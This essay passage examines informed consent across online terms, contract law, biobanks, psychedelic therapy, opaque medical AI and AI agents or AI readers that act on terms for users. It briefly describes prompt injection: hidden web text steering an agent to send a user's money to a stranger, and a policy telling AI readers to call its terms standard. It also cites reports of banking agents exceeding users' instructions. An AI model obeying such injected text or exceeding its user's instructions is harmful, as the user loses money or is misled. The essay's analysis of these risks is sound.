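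People who skip a reasonable disclosure take responsibility for at least some of what they miss, like the pedestrian who ignores the sign. Dougherty mentions terms and conditions, but only those "of reasonable length". Few people would call a document that takes ten minutes to read reasonable when every new website presents another one.

Dougherty argues that consent can also fail even when the person asking for it has done everything possible. A refugee lies trapped in a damaged shelter, and the medic who finds him does not speak his language. She can move him at once, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. She can wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10 percent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills him. Or she can prop up the roof with a beam that will crush his foot. Using gestures, she conveys only that she wants to move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

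Dougherty holds that the refugee's thumbs-up is not valid consent, because he knows nothing about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to do whatever is best for him, as she would if he were unconscious. A thumbs-down would still carry some weight, as uninformed refusals generally do.

This case is the clearest test of Dougherty's view against the minimal view. The refugee knows that he is consenting and what the medic wants to do, and she is not deliberately withholding anything from him. His thumbs-up therefore seems to meet Millum and Bromwich's conditions for valid consent. That is hard to accept when he is unknowingly taking a one-in-two chance of paralysis. Millum and Bromwich could reply that the medic should not rely on his consent because she has a duty of care, not because his consent is defective. But Dougherty's explanation is simpler, and it also covers people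 who ask for consent without owing a professional duty of care.

Dougherty does not require people to understand every detail. If a patient has tried and failed to understand a drug's side effects, she can still accept them if she knows roughly how likely they are and how bad they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites other recent writers who hold that consent can survive poor comprehension if the person knows that her comprehension is poor. Dougherty's condition is stricter, because a person can know that her comprehension is poor without knowing how much she could lose.

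### Agreeing to a surprise

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a person must at least know what kind of act she is permitting. Dougherty tests this with a case in which Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something to her as a surprise. Cameron agrees, and her consent seems valid even though she does not know what Taylor will do.

One reply is that Cameron has a rough range of acts in mind, such as a tickle or a blindfolded walk to a party, and permits anything within it. If Taylor punches her, she can fairly complain that she did not agree to this, even though it surprised her. Dougherty then supposes that Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm and makes her fingers curl, which she did not know was possible. She could hardly have had this in mind, yet many people would still say she had agreed to it. A defender of description understanding could answer that Taylor acts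 permissibly because Cameron wanted a new experience, not because she consented to this one. Dougherty leans toward that answer but thinks the dispute is close.

The surprise seems acceptable because Cameron trusts Taylor, she has a range of acts in mind, and little is at stake. Removing these features one at a time shows what each contributes.

If the request came from a stranger on a bus, Cameron would have no basis for trust. She would have no history from which to guess what he finds amusing, and no reason to think he would stop at something harmless. If she said yes and he performed a card trick, he probably would not have wronged her. But she would have taken a gamble, and her consent would cover much less than it would with a friend. Trust gives her evidence about what will happen and how bad it could be, but it does not create the permission.

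In the tendon case, the known range is gone but the trust and the low stakes remain, and the surprise still seems acceptable. Perhaps the range Cameron agreed to was anything brief, harmless and not humiliating, rather than a list of acts. The stroke on her forearm fits that description even though she could not have imagined it.

When someone consents to an unknown act, low stakes seem to matter more than trust or being able to guess the act. Suppose Cameron agrees to let Taylor surprise her, and he pushes her into a lake where she has a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a rock and being seriously injured. She trusted him, and she could have guessed the act because they often push each other into lakes, but her agreement did not cover that risk. Taylor could have told her about the risk without revealing his plan, and she could then have made a sensible decision. So people may be able to consent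 without knowing what the act is, provided they know the limits of what it could do to them.

Cameron can also pull her arm away or tell Taylor to stop, but nobody can take back location records once an advertiser has copied them. Agreeing to a clause that lets a company use personal data for "new purposes" is therefore like agreeing to a surprise from a stranger who profits from it, without knowing what it might involve or what is at stake, and with no way to stop it partway through.

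### The duty to read and blanket assent

Under contract law's duty to read, people are generally bound by terms they sign, even if they haven't read them. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded every implied warranty. The machine soon stopped working, but the court held her to the form. Courts make exceptions for fraud and misrepresentation.

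The best argument for the duty to read is that the seller can see the buyer's signature but not what the buyer was thinking. If buyers could escape a contract by showing that they had skipped a clause, no seller could rely on a contract, and careless buyers would be better off than careful ones. This argument resembles Dougherty's point about the warning sign, but the duty to read has no exception for terms of unreasonable length. The duty also settles only who bears the loss, not whether the buyer gave moral permission.

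In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn wrote that customers who sign a form specifically agree only to the few terms they bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of transaction. He thought they give a blanket assent to the boilerplate, the standard clauses a company uses for everybody, as long as those clauses are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the bargain.

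The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, excludes a term from an agreement if the company has reason to believe that the customer would not have signed had she known about it. Like Millum and Bromwich's account of disclosure, this rule makes the outcome depend partly on what the better-informed side had reason to think. The woman with the weather app would have a decent argument under it if she could show that the company knew most users would object to the sale of their location data.

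Blanket assent is much like agreeing to a surprise, because the customer does not know what is in the form but has some idea of what such forms usually contain. Margaret Radin, another legal scholar, thinks this is not consent at all. In *Boilerplate* (2013), she argues that lawyers have gradually replaced agreement with weaker substitutes (first assent, then blanket assent, then a mere chance to read) while continuing to speak as if people had agreed. Someone who does not know that a clause exists has made no decision about it. Radin is especially concerned about clauses that remove rights, such as the right to sue in court, because a company that puts them in every form can take away rights that legislatures gave to millions of people.

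Taken literally, Radin's objection would also rule out Cameron's consent, since Cameron makes no decision about the tendon either. People can agree to unknown details if they know the limits, and a customer who signs a parking contract probably does accept an unread clause about which gate to use. But Radin has identified an important difference between a form and a surprise. Cameron's own idea of a surprise limits what Taylor may do. Under blanket assent, a court sets the limits afterward by deciding what is unreasonable, and the customer may never have had any limits in mind. If a harsh but barely reasonable clause binds her, that is because a judge found it tolerable, and saying that she consented to it is misleading.

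### How the views apply to terms

The table applies each view to three situations. Some entries extend a view beyond the cases its defenders discuss. The entries for the duty to read and blanket assent show whether terms legally bind the customer, not whether she has given moral permission.

| View | Unread terms | Misunderstood terms | Terms beyond anyone's comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous authorization | Invalid, unless she knows the important facts from elsewhere or knowingly waives them | Invalid if the mistake concerns something that would affect her decision | Invalid |
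| Successful communication | Invalid, because nothing got across | Invalid for whatever failed to get across | Invalid |
| Full disclosure, minimal understanding | Valid only for acts she knows she is permitting, after a clear and honest disclosure | Valid if she mistakes only the risks or purpose; invalid if she mistakes the act itself | Valid if she can grasp the act and the other side hides nothing; otherwise invalid |
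| Fair transaction | Valid if she had a fair chance to read and little is at stake | Valid if the mistake costs her little | Doubtful, unless someone can establish that the risks are low |
| Dougherty's separate conditions | Valid if the disclosure was reasonable and she knows the main risks and alternatives | Valid if the mistake concerns lesser details and the other side did its part | Valid only if she knows what kind of act it is, roughly how bad and how likely the outcomes are, and what else she could do |
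| Duty to read | Binding, barring fraud or a similar defense | Binding, with the same exceptions | Binding, with the same exceptions |
| Blanket assent | Binding unless unreasonable, indecent or at odds with the bargain | Same test | Hard to apply, because a judge could not assess the terms either |
| Radin's objection | No consent | Doubtful at best | No consent |

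## Consent when nobody can describe the consequences

The company behind the weather app knows that it sells location records, so it could at least tell the woman that in a better notice. Others who ask for consent know less about what will follow. A researcher who freezes a blood sample cannot name the studies that scientists will run on it in twenty years. The maker of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, cannot list what the agent will do.

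Agreeing to something when nobody can describe the consequences is different from waiving information. A patient waives information when somebody has it and she declines to hear it. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to hear them. That patient can still change her mind and ask. When nobody has the information, she has nothing to waive, and agreeing is a gamble. Whether the gamble is reasonable depends largely on what limits her losses.

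### Stored tissue and data

UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and stored their blood, urine and health records for research. In 2006, sequencing one human genome cost millions of dollars. By 2023, the project had sequenced the genomes of nearly all its volunteers. Its founders expected genetic research, but they could not have listed the studies that the sequencing made possible.

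Biobank volunteers usually give broad consent, which is permission for a range of future uses under stated oversight. The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research with human subjects, has included this option since 2019. The consent form must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the later studies. It must also explain what material researchers will keep, for how long (possibly indefinitely), and who may receive it. Unless the researchers plan to tell the donor about each study, they must warn her that they won't, and that she might have refused some of the studies if asked. A donor who signs after that warning comes close to giving a knowing waiver.

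An ethics board then checks that a new study of identifiable samples falls within what the donors permitted. But researchers who remove the identifiers can generally use samples without any consent, because the work no longer counts as research on a human subject under the rule. Few American institutions seem to have adopted broad consent, partly because they would have to keep track of everyone who refused it.

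Recital 33 of the GDPR takes a similar approach. Because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data, it allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research". A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reads this one narrowly. In its 2020 guidelines, the Board still expects researchers to describe their purposes as well as they can, and to seek more specific consent for later stages as the project progresses.

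In *Coding and Consent* (2004), an article about a planned national health database in Iceland, the philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason argued that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. He thought it misleading to call consent informed when the research has not yet been specified. This seems right as a description, because a donor who permits "health research" has not considered any particular study.

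In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, believing it was for diabetes research. The consent form referred more broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders", and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Some of the findings contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and return the blood.

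Defenders of broad consent answer that a donor can sensibly permit studies she has not heard of if someone else limits what they may involve. In *Should Donors Be Allowed to Give Broad Consent to Future Biobank Research?* (2006), Mats Hansson and colleagues set three conditions: the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. These conditions are a good answer to donors who fear a leak of their medical records, but a weaker one to the Havasupai, who objected to the purpose of the research. An ethics board can judge whether a migration study is risky, but it may not know that a donor would find the study offensive.

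Under dynamic consent, researchers go back to the donors. *Dynamic Consent* (2015), by Jane Kaye and colleagues, describes a website where donors learn about new studies, answer requests and change their earlier choices. Nobody could describe a migration study when the Havasupai gave blood, but the researchers could have described it when they proposed it. Dynamic consent therefore works for uses that are unknown now and will become clear later, but it doesn't help when nobody can foresee a study's results.

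Asking donors to approve each study also brings back the problem of reading. If a large biobank approved 500 studies a year and each request took two minutes, a donor would spend almost 17 hours a year answering them. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg argued in *Broad Consent Versus Dynamic Consent in Biobank Research* (2013) that frequent requests could make consent routine, and that broad consent with ethics review is the better choice. A sensible compromise would be to ask donors only about unusual studies, though someone would then have to judge what donors consider unusual.

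Volunteers who withdraw from UK Biobank can stop all further use of their samples and data, but UK Biobank cannot remove their data from analyses that researchers have already finished.

### Psychedelic treatment

A psychiatrist who offers psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, can tell a patient how often others improved in a trial and which side effects are common, such as headache and nausea. In *Single-Dose Psilocybin for a Treatment-Resistant Episode of Major Depression* (2022), Guy Goodwin and colleagues gave 233 patients a single dose with psychological support. After three weeks, symptoms had at least halved in 37 percent of those who took the highest dose, compared with 18 percent of those who took a tiny one.

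A clinician cannot tell a patient what a psilocybin experience will be like or how the patient will see the world afterward. Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2006) gave psilocybin to 36 healthy volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. Two months later, 67 percent of them ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. About three in ten had felt strong fear during it.

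The philosopher L. A. Paul explains the difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting a durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Having a first child or a psychedelic session can be both.

Both features cause trouble for the standard way of making a rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

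expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + ...

A psychiatrist can use trials to estimate the probability of each outcome, but only the patient can decide how much she values each one. If an outcome includes an experience unlike any she has had, she doesn't know what value to give it. Even if she guesses, her preferences may change, and she would then value the same outcome differently.

For example, suppose psilocybin treatment for depression has a 30 percent chance of leaving a committed atheist with strong spiritual beliefs. She now rates that outcome at −20, but she would rate it at +40 once she held those beliefs. If relief from depression adds 4 points on average, the treatment scores −2 by her present values (0.3 × −20 + 4) and +16 by her later ones (0.3 × 40 + 4). She cannot determine which score to use by learning more about psilocybin.

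Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. They would then be choosing the gamble itself, but they would still have to decide whether to take it.

William Smith and Dominic Sisti apply these concerns to medicine in *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* (2021), and call for a more extensive consent process than the one for other psychiatric drugs. The clinician would discuss possible changes in personality and worldview, and prompt the patient to think about what they would mean for her. Although she cannot imagine the session in advance, she can think about how a sudden religious conviction might affect her marriage.

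In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (2024), Daniel Villiger replies that patients often know enough already. They know that they want to escape their present condition and that the treatment is an effective way to do so, so their choice can fit their values even if they cannot picture the experience. The argument is persuasive for someone who has been severely depressed for ten years and tried everything else, but less so for someone with mild symptoms, who has more to lose from a change in her values. In Goodwin's trial, most patients on the highest dose did not see their symptoms fall by half, so a patient also has to consider that she may go through the experience and stay depressed.

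Another reply is that a patient who cannot imagine a drug session can ask a hundred people who have had one whether they regret it. Their answers are useful evidence, but they judge by their current values, some of which the drug may have given them. An atheist who hears from contented converts learns that she would probably be content if she converted, but that may not be what she wants to know.

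Enhanced consent has a drawback: people are suggestible, so a long talk about mystical experiences may help produce them or make their absence disappointing. On balance, the conversation still seems worth having, because it takes an hour before a treatment that already requires many hours of staff time.

Most of the protection in psychedelic trials comes from safeguards other than consent. Trials exclude people with a personal or family history of psychosis, fix the dose and keep trained staff in the room, and an ethics committee reviews these precautions beforehand. The right to withdraw protects patients less than usual. A patient can refuse up to the moment she takes the drug, but she can't simply stop an experience that lasts about six hours, and she is poorly placed to make new decisions during it. Careful therapists therefore settle some questions with her before the session, such as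 whether they may hold her hand.

### Medical AI that doctors cannot explain

Some diagnostic software learns from large numbers of labeled images and gives answers without a usable explanation. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, point out that even the developers often cannot interpret its reasoning. A patient who agrees to a chest X-ray may be agreeing, without realizing it, to a diagnosis that none of the staff can explain.

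Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. The philosopher Alex John London gives the examples of aspirin and lithium in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works. London argues that careful testing of an AI system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of its reasoning. If he is right, a doctor can disclose most of what a patient needs to know without understanding how the software works.

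Tuberculosis screening shows what could be disclosed. The World Health Organization's minimum target for screening tests of this kind is to flag at least 90 percent of people with the disease and clear at least 70 percent of people without it. Suppose a program that just meets this target screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Has tuberculosis | 18 | 2 |
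| Does not | 294 | 686 |

A flagged patient has about a 6 percent chance of having the disease (18 out of 312), so she needs another test but has no reason to panic. A patient the program clears has about a 0.3 percent chance (2 out of 688). These figures would help a patient far more than an explanation of the program's internal calculations. But they hold only if she resembles the people the program was tested on, and a clinic may not know whether she does.

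Published studies do not always provide numbers that patients can use. Brown and Yamoah cite an early evaluation in Tanzania in which CAD4TB, a program that reads chest X-rays, had an area under the curve of 0.84. This means that, given one randomly chosen person with tuberculosis and one without, the program would give the sick person the higher score 84 percent of the time. A patient cannot learn from this figure how likely the program is to miss her disease, because that depends on the score at which the clinic decides to order more tests.

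Whether doctors must mention AI at all is more disputed. I. Glenn Cohen, a health law scholar, concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that under existing American doctrine, patients would generally struggle to win a case against a doctor who didn't disclose that AI had contributed to a recommendation. Some legislatures have since required disclosure, including in Texas, where a law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell their patients.

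In *Are Clinicians Ethically Obligated to Disclose Their Use of Medical Machine Learning Systems to Patients?*, Joshua Hatherley (2025) argues that clinicians have no general ethical duty to disclose this use. He is unconvinced by the usual arguments for such a duty, which appeal to risk, rights, relevance to the decision and autonomy. He also warns that disclosure could harm patients by helping hospitals and developers avoid accountability when someone uses a system badly. A hospital could say that the patient knew about the software and went ahead, a response that people who accept online terms already face.

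Whether a patient needs to be told about diagnostic software probably depends on whether a clinician checks its result. If a radiologist reads the X-ray and uses the software as a second opinion, the patient is right to think that a doctor made the diagnosis, and the software is one of many tools patients aren't told about. If nobody checks the result, the patient is mistaken about who or what is judging her condition. That is a mistake about the act she is permitting, which even the minimal view of consent treats as serious.

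Brown and Yamoah focus on these unchecked systems. In Tanzania, clinics use CAD4TB because radiologists are scarce, and it can run without a trained reader on site. In Ghana, mobile networks offer chatbots that collect symptoms and recommend whether to see a doctor, which may be the only triage some users get. Brown and Yamoah report that screening patients in Tanzania do not learn that software has read their X-rays or how often it makes mistakes, and have no formal way to ask for a human check. Their evidence comes mainly from guidance and published studies. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems, so some clinics may explain more than the documents suggest.

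They propose that patients should know when an autonomous system is involved, receive an explanation suited to their circumstances and be able to have a human override the result. Other writers have defended a right to refuse diagnosis by AI. Telling patients that a system is involved is easy, so clinics have little excuse not to. A right to a human check is harder to provide where clinics bought the software because they had no radiologist. A patient in a remote district might have to choose between the software and no screening, and most people would reasonably choose the software. Giving a second test to everyone the software flags, and telling everyone it clears to return if symptoms persist, may protect her better than a right to a human check that her clinic cannot provide.

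### AI agents that act for their users

Suppose the woman with the weather app asks an AI agent to book her a cheap weekend away and gives it access to her bank account. The agent picks a step, looks at the result and picks another. What it does depends on her request and on the web pages, emails and error messages it encounters. If it had ten plausible options at each of 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ possible sequences. The provider can test a sample of tasks and estimate how often the agent fails, but it cannot list everything the agent might do. The agent may also accept other companies' terms on her behalf.

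Strangers can also influence the woman's agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, hoping an agent will read and follow them. Her agent could then send money to a person she has never heard of while carrying out a task she requested.

Companies have begun to decide in advance who bears the consequences. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) summarizes the social media company's terms that took effect on October 9, 2026. Under these terms, users are responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". Anyone who kept using X on or after that date agreed to the new terms. Outside the EU, the UK and a few other European countries, disputes go to Texas courts, or to arbitration if those courts cannot hear them. Where the law allows, users also give up jury trials and class actions,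 so people with the same complaint about an autonomous feature would each have to bring their own case. ConductAtlas, which publishes machine-written summaries of companies' terms, also reports that X's liability is capped at $100 or the amount the user paid.

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, changed its online banking agreement on November 24, 2026. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access. Continued use of the service counts as acceptance. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) quotes the full agreement, under which the bank does not "monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities", even if someone has manipulated the agent. Customers must revoke an agent's access themselves and keep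 evidence that they did.

Unlike X, the bank did not build these agents and cannot see what the customer asked them to do. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that several large banks have found agents in customers' accounts, some apparently acting beyond their users' instructions. According to her sources, many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity comes from the user. The sources are anonymous, and Morgan Stanley told her that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But if a bank can't tell whether the customer wanted a transfer, it has some reason to want a simple rule.

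Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who gives an employee or relative access has authorized all of that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", and is solely responsible for them unless the law provides otherwise. Training slides by the law firm WSGR (2026) similarly explain that under general agency law, a third party may be able to hold a user to a deal her AI agent made, even if the agent exceeded its instructions, when she made the agent appear to have her authority and the third party reasonably relied on this.

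The comparison with a human helper fails when something goes wrong. A customer usually chooses a helper she knows and can judge whether he is careful. He also knows that if he empties her account, she can sue him or report him to the police. An AI agent owns nothing and cannot go to prison. She could try to recover the money from its provider, but if the provider's terms resemble X's, they already make her responsible.

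Federal law may protect her better than the agreement does. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, generally limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days. Banks cannot remove this protection by contract. But a transfer does not count as unauthorized if it was made by someone she had given access to, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

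This rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so software does not obviously count as one. A bank could argue that the agent is just the customer's tool, so she made the transfer herself, or that she gave access to the company that runs the agent. If a prompt injection caused the transfer, the customer could reply that a thief initiated it and that she never gave the thief access to anything. Her argument seems the strongest of these when there was an attack, but much weaker when the agent simply made a mistake.

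Lawyers and banks have noticed the uncertainty. Lande (2026), who writes about banking law, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under these rules. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, which grew out of a fall 2025 symposium, examines gaps in the existing law. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

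### What stands in for understanding

In all these practices, people agree to something whose consequences nobody can describe, and other protections have to make up for it. The table compares the four practices.

| | Outside review | Ceiling on risk | Withdrawal | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tissue and data | An ethics board checks new studies of identifiable samples | Little physical risk, but no limit on offense or leaks | From future studies only | Not guaranteed, but donors keep the right to sue for negligence |
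| Psychedelic trials | An ethics committee approves the trial | Screening, a fixed dose and trained staff | Until the patient takes the drug | Varies, with the same right to sue |
| Opaque medical AI | Regulators test some systems; oversight is thin in many countries | A second test or a clinician's check, where available | Only if the patient knows about the system and has an alternative | Malpractice law, which fits poorly when no clinician reviewed the result |
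| AI agents | Nobody approves the task beforehand; California is examining bank terms | None, unless the user or the bank sets one | The user can revoke access but may not recover money already sent | Terms place losses on the user; federal law may limit this for personal accounts |

Research consent and AI-agent terms differ most on compensation. The Common Rule forbids consent forms that make volunteers waive their legal rights or that release anyone from liability for negligence. A biobank can therefore ask a donor to accept uncertainty, but not to give up her claim if its staff carelessly publish her records. Wells Fargo similarly promises its debit and credit card customers that they will not be responsible for unauthorized card transactions they report promptly. Its terms for AI agents reverse this by treating the agent's transactions as the customer's own.

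A customer who accepts the losses her agent causes is acting as an insurer, but without an insurer's records of past losses, premiums or cap on payouts. She has no reliable failure rate for the agent and could lose everything in the account.

A company with many users could carry the same risk far more easily. Suppose one user in 10,000 loses $8,000 a year to an agent's mistakes. With a million users, the provider would pay out $800,000 a year, or 80 cents per user. If the failure rate is much higher, compensation would cost more, but users would also need it more. The main objection is that people who are sure of a refund will be careless about what they let an agent do. Making them bear the first $50 of a loss, as Regulation E often does, would preserve some of their caution. It also seems fairer to charge the company that built the agent than a bank that only received its instructions.

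Capping the risk may be easier than arranging compensation. Dougherty's conditions require a person to know roughly how bad an outcome could be, and no one can tell the woman that while her agent has access to her whole account. If she gives it a prepaid card with $200 on it, she knows the most it can spend. Mills reports that most banks allow or are moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. Either limit makes using the agent more like accepting a friend's harmless surprise, where not knowing the details matters much less.

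These limits work for money because a bank can count it. An agent with read-only access can still leak her account history, and an autonomous feature on X could post something defamatory under her name. A prepaid card would not limit the damage from such a post, and under X's terms she would be responsible for it.

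## Letting an AI read and accept terms for you

The woman with the weather app could ask an AI model to read the policy before she taps "I agree". An AI reader, meaning an AI system that reads, summarizes, negotiates or accepts terms for a person, needs only seconds for a document that would take her 24 minutes. This removes most of the burden that makes it rational to skip the terms. Whether it also makes her consent more valid depends on how accurate the AI reader is, whose interests it serves and how much of the decision she hands over.

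### What the person still decides

The simplest AI reader writes a summary. The woman reads it, works out which terms matter to her, and agrees or refuses.

A more active AI warns the user about terms that conflict with preferences she has already stated. *Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (2025) presents one such system, PoliAnalyzer. A language model extracts the data practices from a privacy policy and translates them into a formal policy language, so that comparing them with the user's preferences does not depend on the model's reasoning. If she has said that nobody may sell her location, the system warns her about the clause that allows sales, and she can ignore the rest.

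An AI reader can also negotiate. Few companies will rewrite their terms for one customer, so for an individual this mostly means choosing the best of the settings a company offers. Businesses, by contrast, increasingly use agents to negotiate services and settle payments without direct human involvement, according to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*.

Finally, the program can accept the terms itself. She may hear about the deal afterward or not at all.

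| What the AI does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|
| Summarizes the terms | Which terms matter, and whether to agree |
| Flags conflicts with her preferences | Her preferences in general, and whether to go ahead despite a warning |
| Negotiates | Her priorities, and whether to take the final offer |
| Accepts | Her standing instructions and any limits on them |

As a user delegates more to an AI, she has to decide what she will accept earlier and more generally, before she has seen any particular policy. If she doesn't know what advertisers do with location records, she may not think to mention them in her instructions.

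### How accurately models read terms

In *How Smart are Smart Readers?* (2025), Arbel and Becher had several language models simplify consumer contracts. The models cut the length by 66.9 percent and the reading time by almost 15 minutes. The abstract says the results were readable by fifth-grade students, but a machine-written summary on Arbel's website shows that this was true only of the best model. On average, the reading level fell by about one and a half school grades, and some models made the contracts harder to read.

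The same summary lists several errors by GPT-4. When it simplified the *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause, it left out the customer's right to complain to government agencies. Its version of Netflix's cancellation terms said payments were non-refundable and omitted the exception for refunds the law requires. A customer who believed either version would think she had fewer rights than she did.

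Those models are now several generations old. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current in January 2026. It used the privacy policies of ten popular apps for most tasks, but the first two rows of the table are based on ten policies that experts had labeled by hand.

| Task | Findings that were correct | Relevant passages found |
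|---|---|---|
| Label passages on the company's own data collection | 81.8% | 70.9% |
| Label passages on sharing with other companies | 91.4% | 70.8% |
| Find contradictions within a policy | 9.1% to 26.3% | Unknown |

The models did best at checking whether a policy contained the disclosures the GDPR requires. The best setup on this task scored 94 percent on F1, a measure that combines the two shares in the table.

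For the woman with the weather app, the most worrying figure is the 70.8 percent, which suggests that a model could miss three in ten passages about who else gets her data, though this probably overstates the problem. Experts who label policies also disagree with each other, and Aryal and colleagues found the models' scores comparable to the agreement between human labelers. Newer models may well do better.

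Contradictions were much harder for the models to find. TikTok's policy, for example, says the company does not share personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere lets it share information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Of the 18 real contradictions the models found, 15 each turned up under only one combination of model and prompt, so someone who asks one model once will miss most of them.

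Models also seem to be better at standard terms than at unusual ones. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to identify a hidden clause in each of 119 recent contracts. They were right 87 percent of the time overall and 93.6 percent of the time when the clause matched the usual default, so they must have done worse on the others. An AI reading terms for a customer can see the clause and doesn't need to guess it. But if its expectations influence how it reads, it will be least reliable on the surprising clauses that the customer most needs to hear about.

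Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, built a browser extension that rates a site's privacy policy and answers questions about it. When 22 people tried it, its answers had eight kinds of problem, including invented facts and euphemisms. The researchers then changed the system to retrieve relevant passages from the policy and base its answers on them. When they reran the same questions, the invented facts were gone, but for some questions the system now replied that the policy did not provide enough context for an answer.

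That reply is far more useful than a guess, because the woman cannot learn from any policy whether her insurer will ever see her location records.

### Whether summaries change people's choices

Most experiments with AI readers have been small and have measured how people feel more than what they choose. Language Interaction Lab's *TermSight* (2026) describes a reading tool that splits terms of service into one-sentence summaries and marks whether each clause favors the company or the user. Twenty people read one service's terms with the tool and another's without it. They found reading easier with the tool and were more willing to do it, and they used the summaries to help them approach the original text rather than to replace it.

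Finding a text easy is weak evidence of understanding it. In McDonald and colleagues' experiment, the people who rated layered privacy notices easiest did worst on the telemarketing question. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) tested an AI assistant in a virtual-reality app store and concluded that it supported people's decisions but was not the main factor in them. Some participants found the assistant's many categories overwhelming.

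Summaries can also push people toward a choice. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment in which people were far more likely to express interest in a product after reading an AI summary than after reading one by a human reviewer. The researchers suggested one possible reason, which is that language models give more weight to the beginning of a text. A company that knew this could open its terms with promises about privacy and disclose the sale of location records near the end.

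An AI reader could probably influence people's choices most by finding alternatives. People rarely compare the privacy policies of ten weather apps, but an AI could do it in a minute and recommend one that does not sell location data.

### What AI readers would do to sellers' incentives

Even a small share of buyers with AI readers could change what sellers offer everyone. In the earlier example, a seller earned $20 a sale under good terms and could save another $1 a sale by adding a bad term. Adding it was profitable unless more than about 4.8 percent of buyers noticed the term and left. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 buyers use an AI reader that never misses the term, and all of them leave. The seller earns $21 from each of the other 9,500, or $199,500, which is $500 less than it would earn under good terms.

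If the AI readers catch the term only 71 percent of the time, 355 buyers leave and the seller earns $202,545, which makes the bad term profitable again. To deter the seller, about 6.7 percent of buyers would then have to use AI readers, or 13.4 percent if half of those who get a warning buy anyway. Those shares are still achievable, because a company that built warnings into a popular browser could add more informed buyers in a week than decades of consumer education have.

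Regulators and journalists can use the same technology. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes TermLens, which uses language models to search shopping websites for unfavorable financial terms. These terms were more common on less popular sites, where reputation does little to restrain sellers.

But sellers have AI too, and it makes harsh terms easier to write. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) evaluated clauses drafted by language models and found blanket waivers, such as "User waives all legal claims permanently," and absolute exclusions of liability. A court would probably refuse to enforce that waiver, but customers may believe it, as people often do with fine print. Arbel warns that AI readers could make this worse if they repeat unenforceable terms without mentioning that they are unenforceable.

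In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher point out that firms could also manipulate AI readers with adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. For example, a policy could contain a prompt injection that tells any AI model to describe the terms as standard. Anyone who found that instruction would recognize it as deception, but wording that merely happens to confuse the most popular models would be much harder to condemn.

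The informed-minority effect depends on every buyer getting the same terms, so the most serious threat to it is that sellers might learn to recognize customers who use AI readers. A website that can detect an AI agent can show it good terms and show everyone else bad ones. Websites have legitimate reasons, such as security, to want agents to identify themselves, but a rule requiring agents to do so should probably also forbid websites from offering them different terms.

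### Whether the software's click binds the user

American law allowed software to make contracts long before language models existed. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Its section 14 lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

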